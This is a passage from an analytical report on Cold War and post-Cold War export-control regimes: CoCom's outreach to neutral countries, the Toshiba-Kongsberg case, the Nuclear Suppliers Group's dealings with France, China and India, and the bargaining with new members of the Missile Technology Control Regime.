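| Switzerland | June 1986 | July 1989 | 8 | 4 |
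| Finland | August 1987 | July 1989 | 8 | 4 |
| Austria | December 1987 | March 1988 | 4 | 1 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | July 1987 | 3 | 0 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | October 1987 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Switzerland and Finland had every benefit then available to countries outside CoCom, and Austria expected to have them all by the end of 1990. Sweden received three benefits on one day in 1987 and no more in the next three years. Officials tied benefits to progress, so Sweden had presumably not completed all five elements. This gap was serious because Sweden was one of the two neutral suppliers that had mattered most in 1979.

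South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country's first two benefits were due in late 1990. South Korea was among the last to be rewarded for cooperating, although it perhaps had the least to lose by doing so.

Singapore bargained harder. In 1986 a local newspaper set out Singapore's objections to the memorandum that Washington wanted it to sign. The United States was offering no easier licensing in return. The memorandum covered goods that Singapore was only beginning to produce and that buyers could get elsewhere without controls, and India had been allowed to sign a narrower agreement that covered only American technology. By October 1987 Singapore had two benefits, so the United States had evidently softened its position on incentives, but neither benefit was worth much.

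### Why the offer was weak

The rewards came only from the United States. CoCom as a whole offered outsiders no economic benefit for cooperating and imposed no real penalty on those that refused. Most members had little to offer, because they rarely restricted sales of dual-use goods to countries outside the Communist bloc, so a country that turned down the American terms could still buy from Europe or Japan.

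An American penalty could run into the same problem. While Washington waited for India to sign its agreement, it delayed licences for exports to India. One business source told the 1986 delegation that the delays had cost American exporters hundreds of millions of dollars and helped a Norwegian firm to capture a large share of India's computer market. It is plausible that the delays sent buyers to other suppliers, and Norway was itself a member of CoCom. In 1987 the National Academies recognised that a country might profit by staying outside CoCom and trading without restrictions, and thought that only strict controls by all the members on exports to that country could prevent this. The members never agreed on such controls.

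Much of what the United States could offer was relief from its own re-export rules. Under these rules, a foreign company often needed Washington's permission to resell American goods, and could also need it to sell products that contained American parts. Asian companies complained that a $2 American chip could make a $20,000 machine subject to American licensing. Allies had accepted the rules in the early Cold War, when many advanced products came only from the United States and they depended on it for aid and protection. By the 1980s they had other suppliers. Many companies told the European delegation they were trying to design American parts out of their products. Each success made section 5(k) less valuable, because a firm that used no American parts didn't need relief from American rules.

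The re-export rules also made allies less willing to recruit outsiders. Some members were reluctant to open formal negotiations because they saw the five elements as extending the same extraterritorial approach to more countries. American officials largely overlooked this, partly because they doubted that their allies would insist on all five elements.

### The dispute over the Siberian pipeline

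The worst quarrel over extraterritorial control concerned oil and gas equipment, which CoCom had not agreed to restrict. Several West European countries had signed contracts to help build a pipeline that would bring them Soviet gas. After Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States put sanctions on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union, and in 1982 it extended them to companies in Europe. It also proposed adding such equipment to CoCom's list. Its allies resisted because they understood the list was meant to address military risks rather than punish Soviet conduct.

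European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, as saying her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and reports that the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union. The United States could apply its controls to foreign companies that used American technology, but this was of little use when their own governments ordered them to disobey.

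CoCom survived the dispute. Its members held high-level meetings in 1983, during the confrontation, and in 1985, and agreed on tighter controls. The dispute did more lasting damage to trust in American suppliers. European Commission officials told the 1986 delegation that the restrictions had been a "rude jolt" and had stimulated the search for suppliers that Washington could not interrupt.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the French machines

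The Toshiba-Kongsberg case involved equipment that every CoCom member had agreed to withhold, whereas the pipeline dispute could be put down to a disagreement about what belonged on the list. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell a Soviet trade organisation four machines for cutting ships' propellers, for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could cut complex shapes precisely because they could move along nine axes at once, exceeding CoCom's limit of two.

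Both companies told their governments that the equipment had only two axes. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the case (Wicken 1988), notes that customs services in Norway and Japan were not equipped to inspect such goods and relied on the companies' papers. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine followed them with four smaller propeller-cutting machines, which it described as drilling machines. Accounts differ on how the first sale came to light. According to Wrubel, Japanese officials traced the discovery to a trader who had helped arrange the sale and who allegedly wrote to CoCom in December 1985 after failing to extract money for his silence. Pentagon officials said that a series of clues, not a letter, had led them to it.

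Other firms had made such sales before Toshiba Machine. It had turned down earlier Soviet requests but, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* (1987) reports that Toshiba employees said under interrogation that, while visiting the Leningrad yard, they had seen a French machine cutting a propeller suitable for a quiet submarine. They had good reason to blame others, but France did not deny its sales. It replied that the machines were only slightly above the limit, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom did not work very well.

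Norwegian police found a much wider pattern. They concluded that 140 Kongsberg control units had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most had gone first to companies in other European countries, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them.

These sales show how undercutting spreads among members. Once Toshiba Machine believed that French firms were supplying the shipyard, it could tell itself that refusing would lose it $17 million and change little. CoCom's secrecy made this worse because members could not easily check rumours about rivals.

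CoCom had no sanctions for members that broke its rules, so it left punishment to national governments. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. France had changed course earlier, and evidence of what the Soviet Union was taking seems to have influenced it more than any threat from its allies. In 1981 its intelligence services obtained the Farewell papers, which included lists of Western technology the Soviet Union wanted, and the government assigned its national defence secretariat to investigate evasion.

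Nobody has established how much harm the propeller machines did. One Pentagon official estimated that they saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of development and would cost the United States $25–30 billion in new submarine detection. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to help decide how much effort preventing the sale would have justified. American officials also changed their minds about which machines had made the submarine propellers, and the Soviet navy was making its submarines quieter by other means as well.

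### What CoCom achieved

Estimates of CoCom's overall effect are not much firmer. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

The gloomiest estimate comes from the US Defense Department, which used the Farewell papers to calculate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Taken literally, this means that Soviet industry covered about 16 years of American progress in ten. The department was campaigning for tighter controls and had an interest in showing large losses of technology. Its figures also fit badly with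 Mountain's, which put the lead in electronics in 1978 at no more than the department's mid-1980s figure for microelectronics, though the two may have been measuring different things. It seems safe to say that the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western electronics despite CoCom and still remained behind. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap was due to the controls, because Soviet industry was poor at using what it obtained.

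In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired. Controls on what Swedish or South Korean factories made would have done little to stop those operations. Controls on re-exports were more relevant, because some of the smuggling ran through neutral countries. Sweden's main problem was with traders who set up companies there purely to resell restricted technology to the East. The neutrals' agreements mostly covered goods from CoCom countries and left out the neutrals' own. They may therefore have addressed the larger problem of the 1980s, the diversion of CoCom members' technology, while doing little about sales of technology made outside CoCom, which would become a bigger problem as industries there improved.

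## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with France, China and India

The Soviet Union, CoCom's main target, was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington and Moscow were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 prompted the group's creation. The plutonium for the test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The reactor had no international safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed, as Stewart explains in *Finally a functional regime* (2025).

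### Why France had to be included

A committee of nuclear exporters, the Zangger Committee, already existed. Its members were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty requires safeguards on exports of nuclear material and specially designed equipment, and the committee listed the items that needed them. The list left out technology, such as the know-how for building an enrichment plant, because the treaty's wording did not cover it. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and would not accept rules based on it.

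In the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), written two months before India's test, American officials judged the Zangger Committee too narrow in membership and scope and proposed talks with other suppliers. They feared that exporters would disregard the committee if France might "undercut them" by selling listed items without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

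France's decision also affected who else would join. By December 1974, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting. West Germany would come only if every key supplier did, and Japan had not answered. US officials thought neither was likely to join without France.

France had its own reasons to cooperate. American officials thought it would not want new nuclear powers to erode its status, or new enrichment plants to compete with the ones it was paying for. France also depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. But French diplomats feared that they would be isolated in the group, and that other countries would accuse them of joining a cartel of nuclear "haves".

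The French foreign minister therefore asked for assurances, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, gave them in April 1975. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts that members had already signed, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. Seven suppliers met in London later that month.

The promise of consensus soon kept the group from adopting a stricter rule. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted it to require, as it does now, "full-scope" safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. According to Stewart, Britain reckoned in 1975 that four of the seven founders supported this and that two more would go along if France did. France refused because it saw the condition as a way of imposing the NPT on countries that had rejected it. Kissinger decided not to press the point. The guidelines the group agreed on in November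 required safeguards on the items members exported and called for "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology.

Even so, the group probably did better with France than without it. A stricter agreement among only the suppliers willing to sign it would have left out France and West Germany, whose sales were causing particular alarm. West Germany was selling nuclear technology to Brazil under safeguards that Washington thought too loose, and France had agreed to supply South Korea and Pakistan with reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

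### What became of the French contracts

France completed neither sale, but the group's rules had little to do with it. For sensitive deals that predated the guidelines, members relied on direct talks between governments.

Gheorghe recounts in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that, in South Korea's case, the United States first proposed a multinational reprocessing centre. This gave South Korea another offer to bargain with, so the United States turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea dropped the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

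France also gave way over Pakistan. According to Stewart, it told the Pakistani government in March 1977 that it was cancelling the deal. By then, Pakistan was pursuing a different route to a bomb, enriching uranium in centrifuges, so the cancellation achieved less than it would have a few years earlier.

### Suppliers, buyers and thwarters

Gheorghe fits episodes like these into a general theory of how nuclear weapons spread. In it, buyers look for technology that would let them build a bomb, or at least be able to build one at short notice, which she calls hedging. Suppliers compete for market share, and the great powers act as "thwarters", trying to keep that competition from giving buyers what they want.

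A buyer gains from having many suppliers because each fears losing the order to another. With ten to choose from, it can set four against one another in 210 combinations. It may get a lower price, a larger reactor that also produces more plutonium, or looser conditions on use. India was good at using this competition in the 1950s. The head of its atomic programme accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to supply a reactor, and Indian officials then told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. They also told Britain that other governments were interested in helping India build a research reactor. Britain supplied a better design than the one France had offered, and its design left India with more control.

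Thwarters respond by organising suppliers into a cartel that restricts dangerous sales. Members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lack them and attach safeguards to what they do sell. She expects this to work best when one power dominates, because it can press suppliers without having to consult a rival. Two great powers can manage it when relations between them are fairly calm. Several great powers will struggle to agree on rules or on how to punish violators.

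| Great powers | Rivalry | Predicted control of the market | Predicted spread of weapons | Period | Countries that acquired them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | Untested | – |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74 | 7 |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | Untested | – |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90 | 2 |
| One | None | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014 | 1, while another disarmed |

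To test the theory, Gheorghe identified who supplied each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She compared changes in the number of suppliers and sales with the number of countries that had or wanted nuclear weapons, then examined India, South Korea and Romania in detail. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants were largely unrestricted before 1975 and fell steeply afterwards. The few sales since 1991 went to countries that already had such technology.

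The count of nuclear-armed countries is less certain than the fall in sales. Gheorghe counts India from 1974, but some scholars do not, because India called its explosion peaceful. If India were instead counted from a date between 1975 and 1990, the totals would be six countries in the 30 years to 1974 and three in the next 16. That is roughly one every five years in both periods, with no slowdown.

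Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, accepts that the distribution of power matters but finds a simpler explanation for the trends. The NPT, regional nuclear-free zones and the norms around them all grew stronger over the same decades. Suppliers also learned from experience. The United States had promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s and came to understand the risk partly by watching what India did with it. Either process could have reduced sales whatever the balance of power. Gheorghe's theory differs most clearly from this explanation in predicting that weapons will spread faster as power passes to several rival states, but her data end just as she thinks that shift in power began.

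Her case studies don't fully settle the matter either. American pressure on two sellers did more to stop South Korea than anything the group had agreed. In 1978 Romania bought hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium, from a French firm. The firm charged less than its American competitor and accepted lighter inspections, although France had belonged to the group for three years. Romania stopped buying from the West soon afterwards, partly because it feared full-scope safeguards, but it turned to a purely civilian programme only after its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in 1989. The change of government may explain that turn just as well as the change in the market does.

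### Fourteen years without a full meeting

The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991, although Gheorghe calls it "highly effective" in the late Cold War. In 1977 the new Carter administration took up full-scope safeguards again, and France talked of leaving the group. American attention was also shifting to reprocessing. Washington launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, and Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that this had shelved the argument over safeguards. France opposed more meetings because it thought developing countries would see the suppliers as ganging up on them.

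The guidelines stayed in force, and the two superpowers kept cooperating. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes how both pursued a West German exporter who was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan under false declarations. But the suppliers lacked a forum for extending controls to new goods, and Pakistan was already buying goods that the guidelines did not cover.

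### The Khan network

In 1974, A. Q. Khan supplied Pakistan with centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned home the next year to run the enrichment programme and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy equipment. Much of this equipment was not on the group's list because it was dual-use. Inverters, for example, control the electricity supply to motors in ordinary industrial machines, but some high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges.

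Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. There were no group meetings where it could raise this, so it restricted its own exports and approached other governments separately. It started with five countries that it believed made inverters, including the United States and West Germany, and six more that it thought might. It left out other countries that could probably have started making them if they wished, including China, India, Brazil and the Soviet Union. Some of the governments it approached agreed to controls, but coverage remained patchy.

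Stewart argues that regular meetings would probably have made the group the main place for coordinating such controls. That seems right, but the controls might still have come too late to stop Pakistan's first centrifuges, which were working by 1978. When members later negotiated a dual-use list, they took nine months, even though the shock of Iraq's secret programme had given them reason to hurry. Earlier controls might have done more to slow the later expansion of Pakistan's programme.

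Pakistani centrifuge technology later reached Iran and North Korea. Pakistani officials blamed a rogue private network, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government itself had shown interest in exporting centrifuges. The effect of Pakistan's membership would have depended on who was behind the sales. If the government approved them, Pakistan was acting as a supplier outside the group, and a promise from it might have stopped them. If Khan and his associates acted alone, a promise would have helped only if the government enforced it against them.

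Membership had not stopped European firms from selling to Khan either, because member governments promise to control listed goods, and companies can still sell unlisted ones. The later remedy, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country, whether or not it is a member, to control sensitive exports and to make it a crime for private actors to help spread nuclear weapons. The resolution formally covers dealers everywhere, but catching them still depends on each country's officials.

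### The revival and the new suppliers

The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the group back together. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* includes Iraq among the latecomers that ran into supplier discipline, but the dual-use goods Iraq had managed to import persuaded members that their discipline was too weak. France had meanwhile decided to join the NPT, which removed the old obstacle. In April 1992, 17 years after the first London meeting, members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply to countries without nuclear weapons.

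Several capable suppliers stayed outside the group throughout the 1980s. The founders had discussed inviting developing countries as early as 1975, but the United States hesitated to invite Brazil because it did not want to expose its nuclear talks there to the Soviet Union. As the group prepared to meet again in 1991, a Soviet representative suggested including countries such as India. The Soviet Union then accepted a meeting of the existing members, though it regretted the absence of emerging suppliers.

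The United States worked to bring outside suppliers into the group. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined during the 1990s, and China in 2004. Hibbs says Washington arranged side payments to persuade some new members to accept the rules. Suppliers that stayed out also found few buyers for sensitive goods, because members treated such sales as black-market trade and most buyers were unwilling to risk the consequences.

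After joining, suppliers still competed to sell goods that the rules allow. Argentina won an order for a research reactor from Saudi Arabia in 2015, and Gheorghe attributes the deal to Saudi Arabia's skill in exploiting rivalry among sellers.

### China's reactors for Pakistan

China joined the group in 2004, and its record since then is a good test of whether membership changes a supplier's conduct. It had already sold Pakistan two power reactors for a site at Chashma. According to Hibbs, China told the group when it joined that it would continue to fuel them, but did not disclose any plans to sell more. The 1992 rule barred new sales because Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards.

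In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to supply more reactors but would not announce them until the United States and India had completed their own nuclear agreement. China announced two more reactors at Chashma in 2010. It said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them, relying on an exemption for supply agreements made before the safeguards rule. The United States objected, and China produced no contract to support its claim. Other members gradually stopped pursuing the matter, and China went on to build larger reactors near Karachi.

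Russia had done much the same for India. In the late 1990s it justified a reactor sale by citing a 1988 agreement, which critics in the group considered a general framework that did not firmly commit Russia to supply anything. In 2001 it sent fuel for India's Tarapur reactors under an exception for urgent safety needs. Nearly all the other members thought these exports broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the fuel shipments in 2004. It resumed them in 2006 with little protest, because by then the United States also wanted nuclear trade with India. Pressure from other members seems to have had some effect, but only while the most powerful of them kept it up.

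Membership appears to have changed how China justified its sales to Pakistan more than whether it made them, though nobody can say what China would have sold if it had not joined. Pakistan was a close ally that could offer China's navy access to a port, and China's state nuclear company wanted to establish itself as an exporter. The group had no penalty to deter the sales. However, the disputed sales were of power reactors, which cannot make bomb material without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Officials from member governments also told Hibbs they were confident that no member would knowingly approve listed exports to a weapons programme.

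### India's exemption and its bid for membership

The US–India agreement that China was waiting for needed the group's consent, because India did not accept full-scope safeguards either. The United States considered asking for general criteria that a country would have to meet. But the United States, France and Russia all hoped to sell reactors to India, and they pressed for an exception for India alone. Several governments objected but gave way under American pressure, and the group approved the exception in September 2008.

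In return, India promised to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, accept an Additional Protocol, and separate its civilian facilities from its military ones so that inspectors could visit the civilian sites. Reitmann's 2025 guide to the group, written for a research centre in Vienna, lists these commitments.

The group thus gained India's adherence without giving it a vote, but it also gave up its strongest leverage over India, which could now import reactors and fuel without joining. The American company Westinghouse, for example, negotiated the outline of a deal for six reactors that might have been worth over $20 billion.

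India wanted full membership as well, and the group began considering it in 2011. Some members worried that India, once admitted, would veto Pakistan's membership. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, got India to agree in principle not to do so. The Obama administration pressed hard for a decision before it left office, and most of the resistance faded, but China still objected.

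China had earlier made its consent conditional on its own admission to the missile regime, which India joined that year. The United States opposed admitting China. China then insisted that India join the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Indian diplomats and some members told Hibbs that the real reason was rivalry. They said membership would strengthen India's case for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and that India might become a competitor in selling reactors. India pursues membership and the council seat together. India Gazette reports that the 2026 joint statement in which Slovakia backed India's entry to the group also recorded support for a permanent seat. Even with such endorsements, India cannot join while any member objects.

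Austria, Ireland and New Zealand also had doubts. They had objected to special treatment for a country outside the NPT, and thought India's admission would weaken a treaty that nearly every other country had accepted. Critics also point out that nuclear material still passes between India's military and civilian facilities, and that a 49th member would make consensus harder to reach. Supporters answer that the group cannot stay credible for long if it leaves out countries with nuclear weapons and advanced fuel industries.

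France's history complicates the argument from principle, because France had not joined the treaty when it helped to found the group. But France could later join and keep its weapons, which India cannot do because the treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers.

Admitting India looks less urgent as a way to reduce leakage. India already promises to follow the guidelines, and it had announced no concrete plans to export power reactors when Hibbs wrote. Access to other members' intelligence would help India's licensing officials, but Reitmann says members now share less of it as relations between them worsen. Pakistan, which has also sought membership, is a harder case. Its centrifuges went to Iran and North Korea, so its restraint could matter a great deal, but that record is also one reason members will not admit it.

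### The charge that the group is a cartel

Countries that import nuclear technology have long accused the group of protecting its members' power and profits. The founders' own papers give some support to this charge. Britain's aims in 1975 included preserving its status as a nuclear-armed state and sparing its industry unnecessary burdens. American officials expected France's investments in enrichment to make it more willing to restrict the technology. The early meetings were secret, and members published their guidelines in 1978 partly to answer complaints about a "secret cartel". The exception for India made the rules look even less fair, because it gave a country outside the NPT a privilege that others could get only by accepting full-scope safeguards.

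The group replies that nearly all the exports its members have refused under the guidelines were bound for countries with nuclear programmes that inspectors could not fully monitor. Reitmann adds that a 2022 UN report on undue restrictions contained no evidence that export controls needlessly hinder peaceful trade. In the European Union, controls of all kinds covered 2 per cent of exports that year and blocked 0.04 per cent.

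Those percentages are a weak answer to a country that wants nuclear technology in particular, and they leave out orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal. The group's defence is more convincing for reactors than for enrichment. A country that accepts full-scope safeguards can invite several members to compete for a reactor order, which members of an ordinary cartel would not normally do. If the same country wants an enrichment plant but lacks the technology, it will struggle to find a member willing to sell one, and will remain a customer of the companies that already enrich uranium.

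## What new members of the Missile Technology Control Regime gave up and received

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can let a country buy a reactor while refusing it an enrichment plant. Peaceful and military trade are harder to separate in the missile regime, because a rocket that launches a satellite uses almost the same technology as one that carries a warhead. Several of the countries the regime most needed to recruit were building such rockets. These countries were potential suppliers whose programmes members had been trying to stop. Negotiations therefore covered what a country could keep as well as what it could sell.

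### Category I and the satellite launcher

The regime's Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, their main parts, such as engines and guidance sets, and the plants that make them. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) explains that a crude nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kilograms, and that 300 kilometres was the relevant distance in the most compact regions where someone might use one, chiefly the Middle East.

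Officials are presumed to refuse Category I exports. They can make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about use, but they can't make exceptions for production plants. Category II covers propellants, instruments, structural materials and other components, which officials judge case by case.

Satellite launchers are also in Category I. The United States needed about 18 months to persuade the other founders to accept this, because it meant restricting civilian trade and possibly damaging joint space projects.

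Governments can also disagree about whether a missile exceeds the thresholds, because a rocket with a lighter warhead flies further. China advertised its M-11 missile as having a range of 280 kilometres. American officials argued that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry 500 kilograms. China did not accept this way of measuring until 1994.

### From seven members to 35

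The first gaps the founders tried to close were in Europe. In the winter of 1987–88, it emerged that West European firms were helping Argentina build the Condor II missile. Some of these firms were from countries that had just founded the regime, but the Swedish and Swiss suppliers were outside it. The European Community was also due to remove its internal trade barriers at the end of 1992. After that, a French company could send a guidance part to a Community country outside the regime, and a trader there could ship it on to a missile programme. The Bush administration therefore pressed for every Community country to join.

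Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, counts 13 countries that joined between August 1990 and June 1993, although the dates in the article give 12. Most were West European democracies, and recruiting them seems to have taken little bargaining.

The next members were harder cases. Argentina and Hungary joined in 1993; Brazil, Russia and South Africa in 1995; Turkey in 1997; and the Czech Republic, Poland and Ukraine in 1998, bringing the total to 32. Only South Korea (2001), Bulgaria (2004) and India (2016) have joined since. Zaborsky (1997), in *U.S. Missile Nonproliferation Strategy Toward the NIS and China*, notes that the founders had limited their exports for the sake of security and needed no side payments, whereas later candidates increasingly asked for benefits that had little to do with missiles.

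### Argentina and South Africa

Argentina's air force wanted the Condor II missile after losing the Falklands War in 1982 because it could reach the islands from the mainland. Iraq agreed to provide about three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as a middleman. According to NTI, more than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms worked on the project.

The United States wanted Argentina to end its missile project and give up the hardware. In September 1989, President Carlos Menem was told in Washington that his country could lose American credits if it refused. As a reward, a memorandum in February 1993 authorised the sale of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems to Argentina. Washington also offered to sponsor its membership if it handed over all the sensitive material. Air force officers held some of this back, and the Los Angeles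 Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reports that two guidance systems and three computers were among the missing parts that Argentina shipped in September 1993. Argentina joined the regime before the end of the year.

Argentina gave up less than it seemed to. The missile had never flown, Iraq had stopped paying in 1989, and Egypt had pulled out. One estimate put the cost of continuing alone at $6.6 billion or more, while Argentine prices were rising by 40 per cent a month. Even so, Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the members' embargo and American pressure. Argentina's finances and this outside pressure probably both mattered, since the embargo made an unaffordable project even more expensive.

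South Africa was building a satellite launcher with Israeli help. The United States imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor, the South African arms corporation, and pressed the government to end the programme. It also argued that the launcher would never pay for itself in a market that proven rockets already dominated. This argument came from a study the Pentagon had commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. The study also warned that a country with an unprofitable launcher might sell the technology to recover its costs. South Africa gave up the launcher about two years before it joined the regime. In return, it expected easier access to sensitive dual-use goods.

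### The 1993 policy and Brazil

The Clinton administration changed the terms in September 1993. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) supported "prudent expansion" of the regime to countries that accepted non-proliferation standards, enforced effective export controls and abandoned "offensive ballistic missile programs". Applicants could now keep a civilian space launcher. The United States would still oppose launchers outside the regime and would not encourage new ones inside it, but it would consider exports to members' peaceful space programmes case by case. Previously, its default had been to refuse such exports, even to members.

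The change came too late for Argentina to keep a launcher, but Brazil benefited. Brazil had been working on a satellite launcher, the VLS, since 1979. Brazilian firms had also used technology from related research rockets to develop ballistic missiles. By the early 1990s, the members' embargo had almost halted the VLS, which lacked a guidance system. The United States had also persuaded France to stop a sale of rocket-motor technology, which the launch company Arianespace had offered Brazil to help win a contract for two satellites.

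According to *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996), Brazil moved its space programme from a military-led commission to a civilian agency in 1994 and promised to follow the regime's guidelines. In August 1995 its president renounced long-range missiles. The Senate passed an export control law on 5 October, and six days later the members admitted Brazil, on condition that it had ended three missile projects. The United States had removed another obstacle by waiving the sanctions due over the sale of Russian missile technology to Brazil.

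Brazil hoped that German, British or French companies would now help it finish the VLS rocket, and that foreign customers would use its launch site near the equator. Joining made such help permissible, but no member had to provide it. In 1996 the rocket still had no complete guidance system, and its first launch had slipped to 1997.

Brazil had other reasons to change course. Its rivalry with Argentina had faded, and it wanted a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Officials also expected better relations with Washington after joining, according to a cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1996). The promise of technology may therefore have mattered less than the embargo and the wish for international standing.

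### The "missile supermarket" objection

Some critics of the 1993 policy said it would turn the regime into a "missile supermarket", which countries would join to build bigger rockets. Senators John McCain and Jeff Bingaman argued that it would undermine American efforts to stop missiles from spreading. The administration's motives were partly commercial. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Ease Export of Rocket Technology* (1993) describes a review intended to balance non-proliferation against the need for export jobs, particularly in the struggling aerospace industry.

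Bowen compares the policy to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries keep civilian nuclear power. The comparison is weakened by the fact that international inspectors check civilian reactors, but nobody does the same for satellite launchers. The RAND study concluded that safeguards could not stop launcher technology from ending up in missiles. If so, the main protection is the new member's intention to keep its promise.

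Membership seems to have made trade easier, though not automatically. Ozga notes that in the early 1990s American law still required guarantees about the use of controlled items from every member except Canada, while other governments tended to assume that fellow members shared their concerns. Beck, Craft and colleagues (2002) interviewed and surveyed more than 100 officials and experts for *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls*. They found that members examined trade with one another less carefully than trade with outsiders, and that some recent entrants lacked effective controls, which made those countries attractive places for weapons programmes to buy from.

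Brazil was still looking for guidance technology a year after joining, so its early experience gives the supermarket objection little support. Russia's case supports it better. Macartney (2023), in *Evolving Threats, Un-evolving Solutions*, argues that the export control regimes' inclusive approach gave Russia more access to Western technology, and that this helped its military.

### Russia's engines for India

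In June 1990 the Soviet Union promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines. Five months later, its space officials agreed to supply India with cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them. India wanted the engines to launch satellites, and they are awkward for a missile that must be ready to fire because liquid hydrogen has to stay extremely cold. But rocket engines were in Category I, and the guidelines ruled out exporting the means to produce them. The Soviet government considered the sale consistent with its promise, but the US government considered it a clear violation.

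In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian space organisations, barring them from buying American equipment or selling to the United States. In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened more sanctions but also offered the prospect of "billions" in space business. In July, Russia agreed to send India engines without the know-how or equipment to produce them, which removed most of the contract's value. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) values the whole deal at $350 million and the engines alone at perhaps $2–3 million each.

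Russia's reward was entry to the commercial launch market. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States and Russia Regarding International Trade* (1993) let Russian companies launch up to eight large commercial satellites into high orbits by the end of 2000, plus one for Inmarsat, with no more than two such launches in any 12 months. It also allowed three launches for Iridium, a satellite phone system. A Russian bid more than 7.5 per cent below the cheapest Western one would trigger consultations. In 1996 the two governments raised the limit to between 16 and 20 satellites.

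The United States also wanted to protect its own launch companies, so it set a quota on the satellite launches Russia could sell. It could grant or withhold this business because any satellite containing controlled American technology needed an export licence. Russia therefore stood to lose years of launch business if it returned to forbidden sales.

Russia was also invited in December 1993 to become a full partner in the international space station, which Millar (2001) calls the centrepiece of the two countries' space agreements. Zaborsky puts the payments for Russian hardware and launches at $400 million.

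*Russia's selfish volte face* (India Environment Portal, 1993) reports that Yuri Koptev, who headed the Russian space team in the negotiations, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. He added that stopping the deal would remove a potential competitor in the launch market. These were estimates of revenue rather than profit, and Koptev had a settlement to defend. Even so, he came close to stating the joining condition openly. By his figures, the side payment exceeded the forgone sale even before counting any sanctions avoided.

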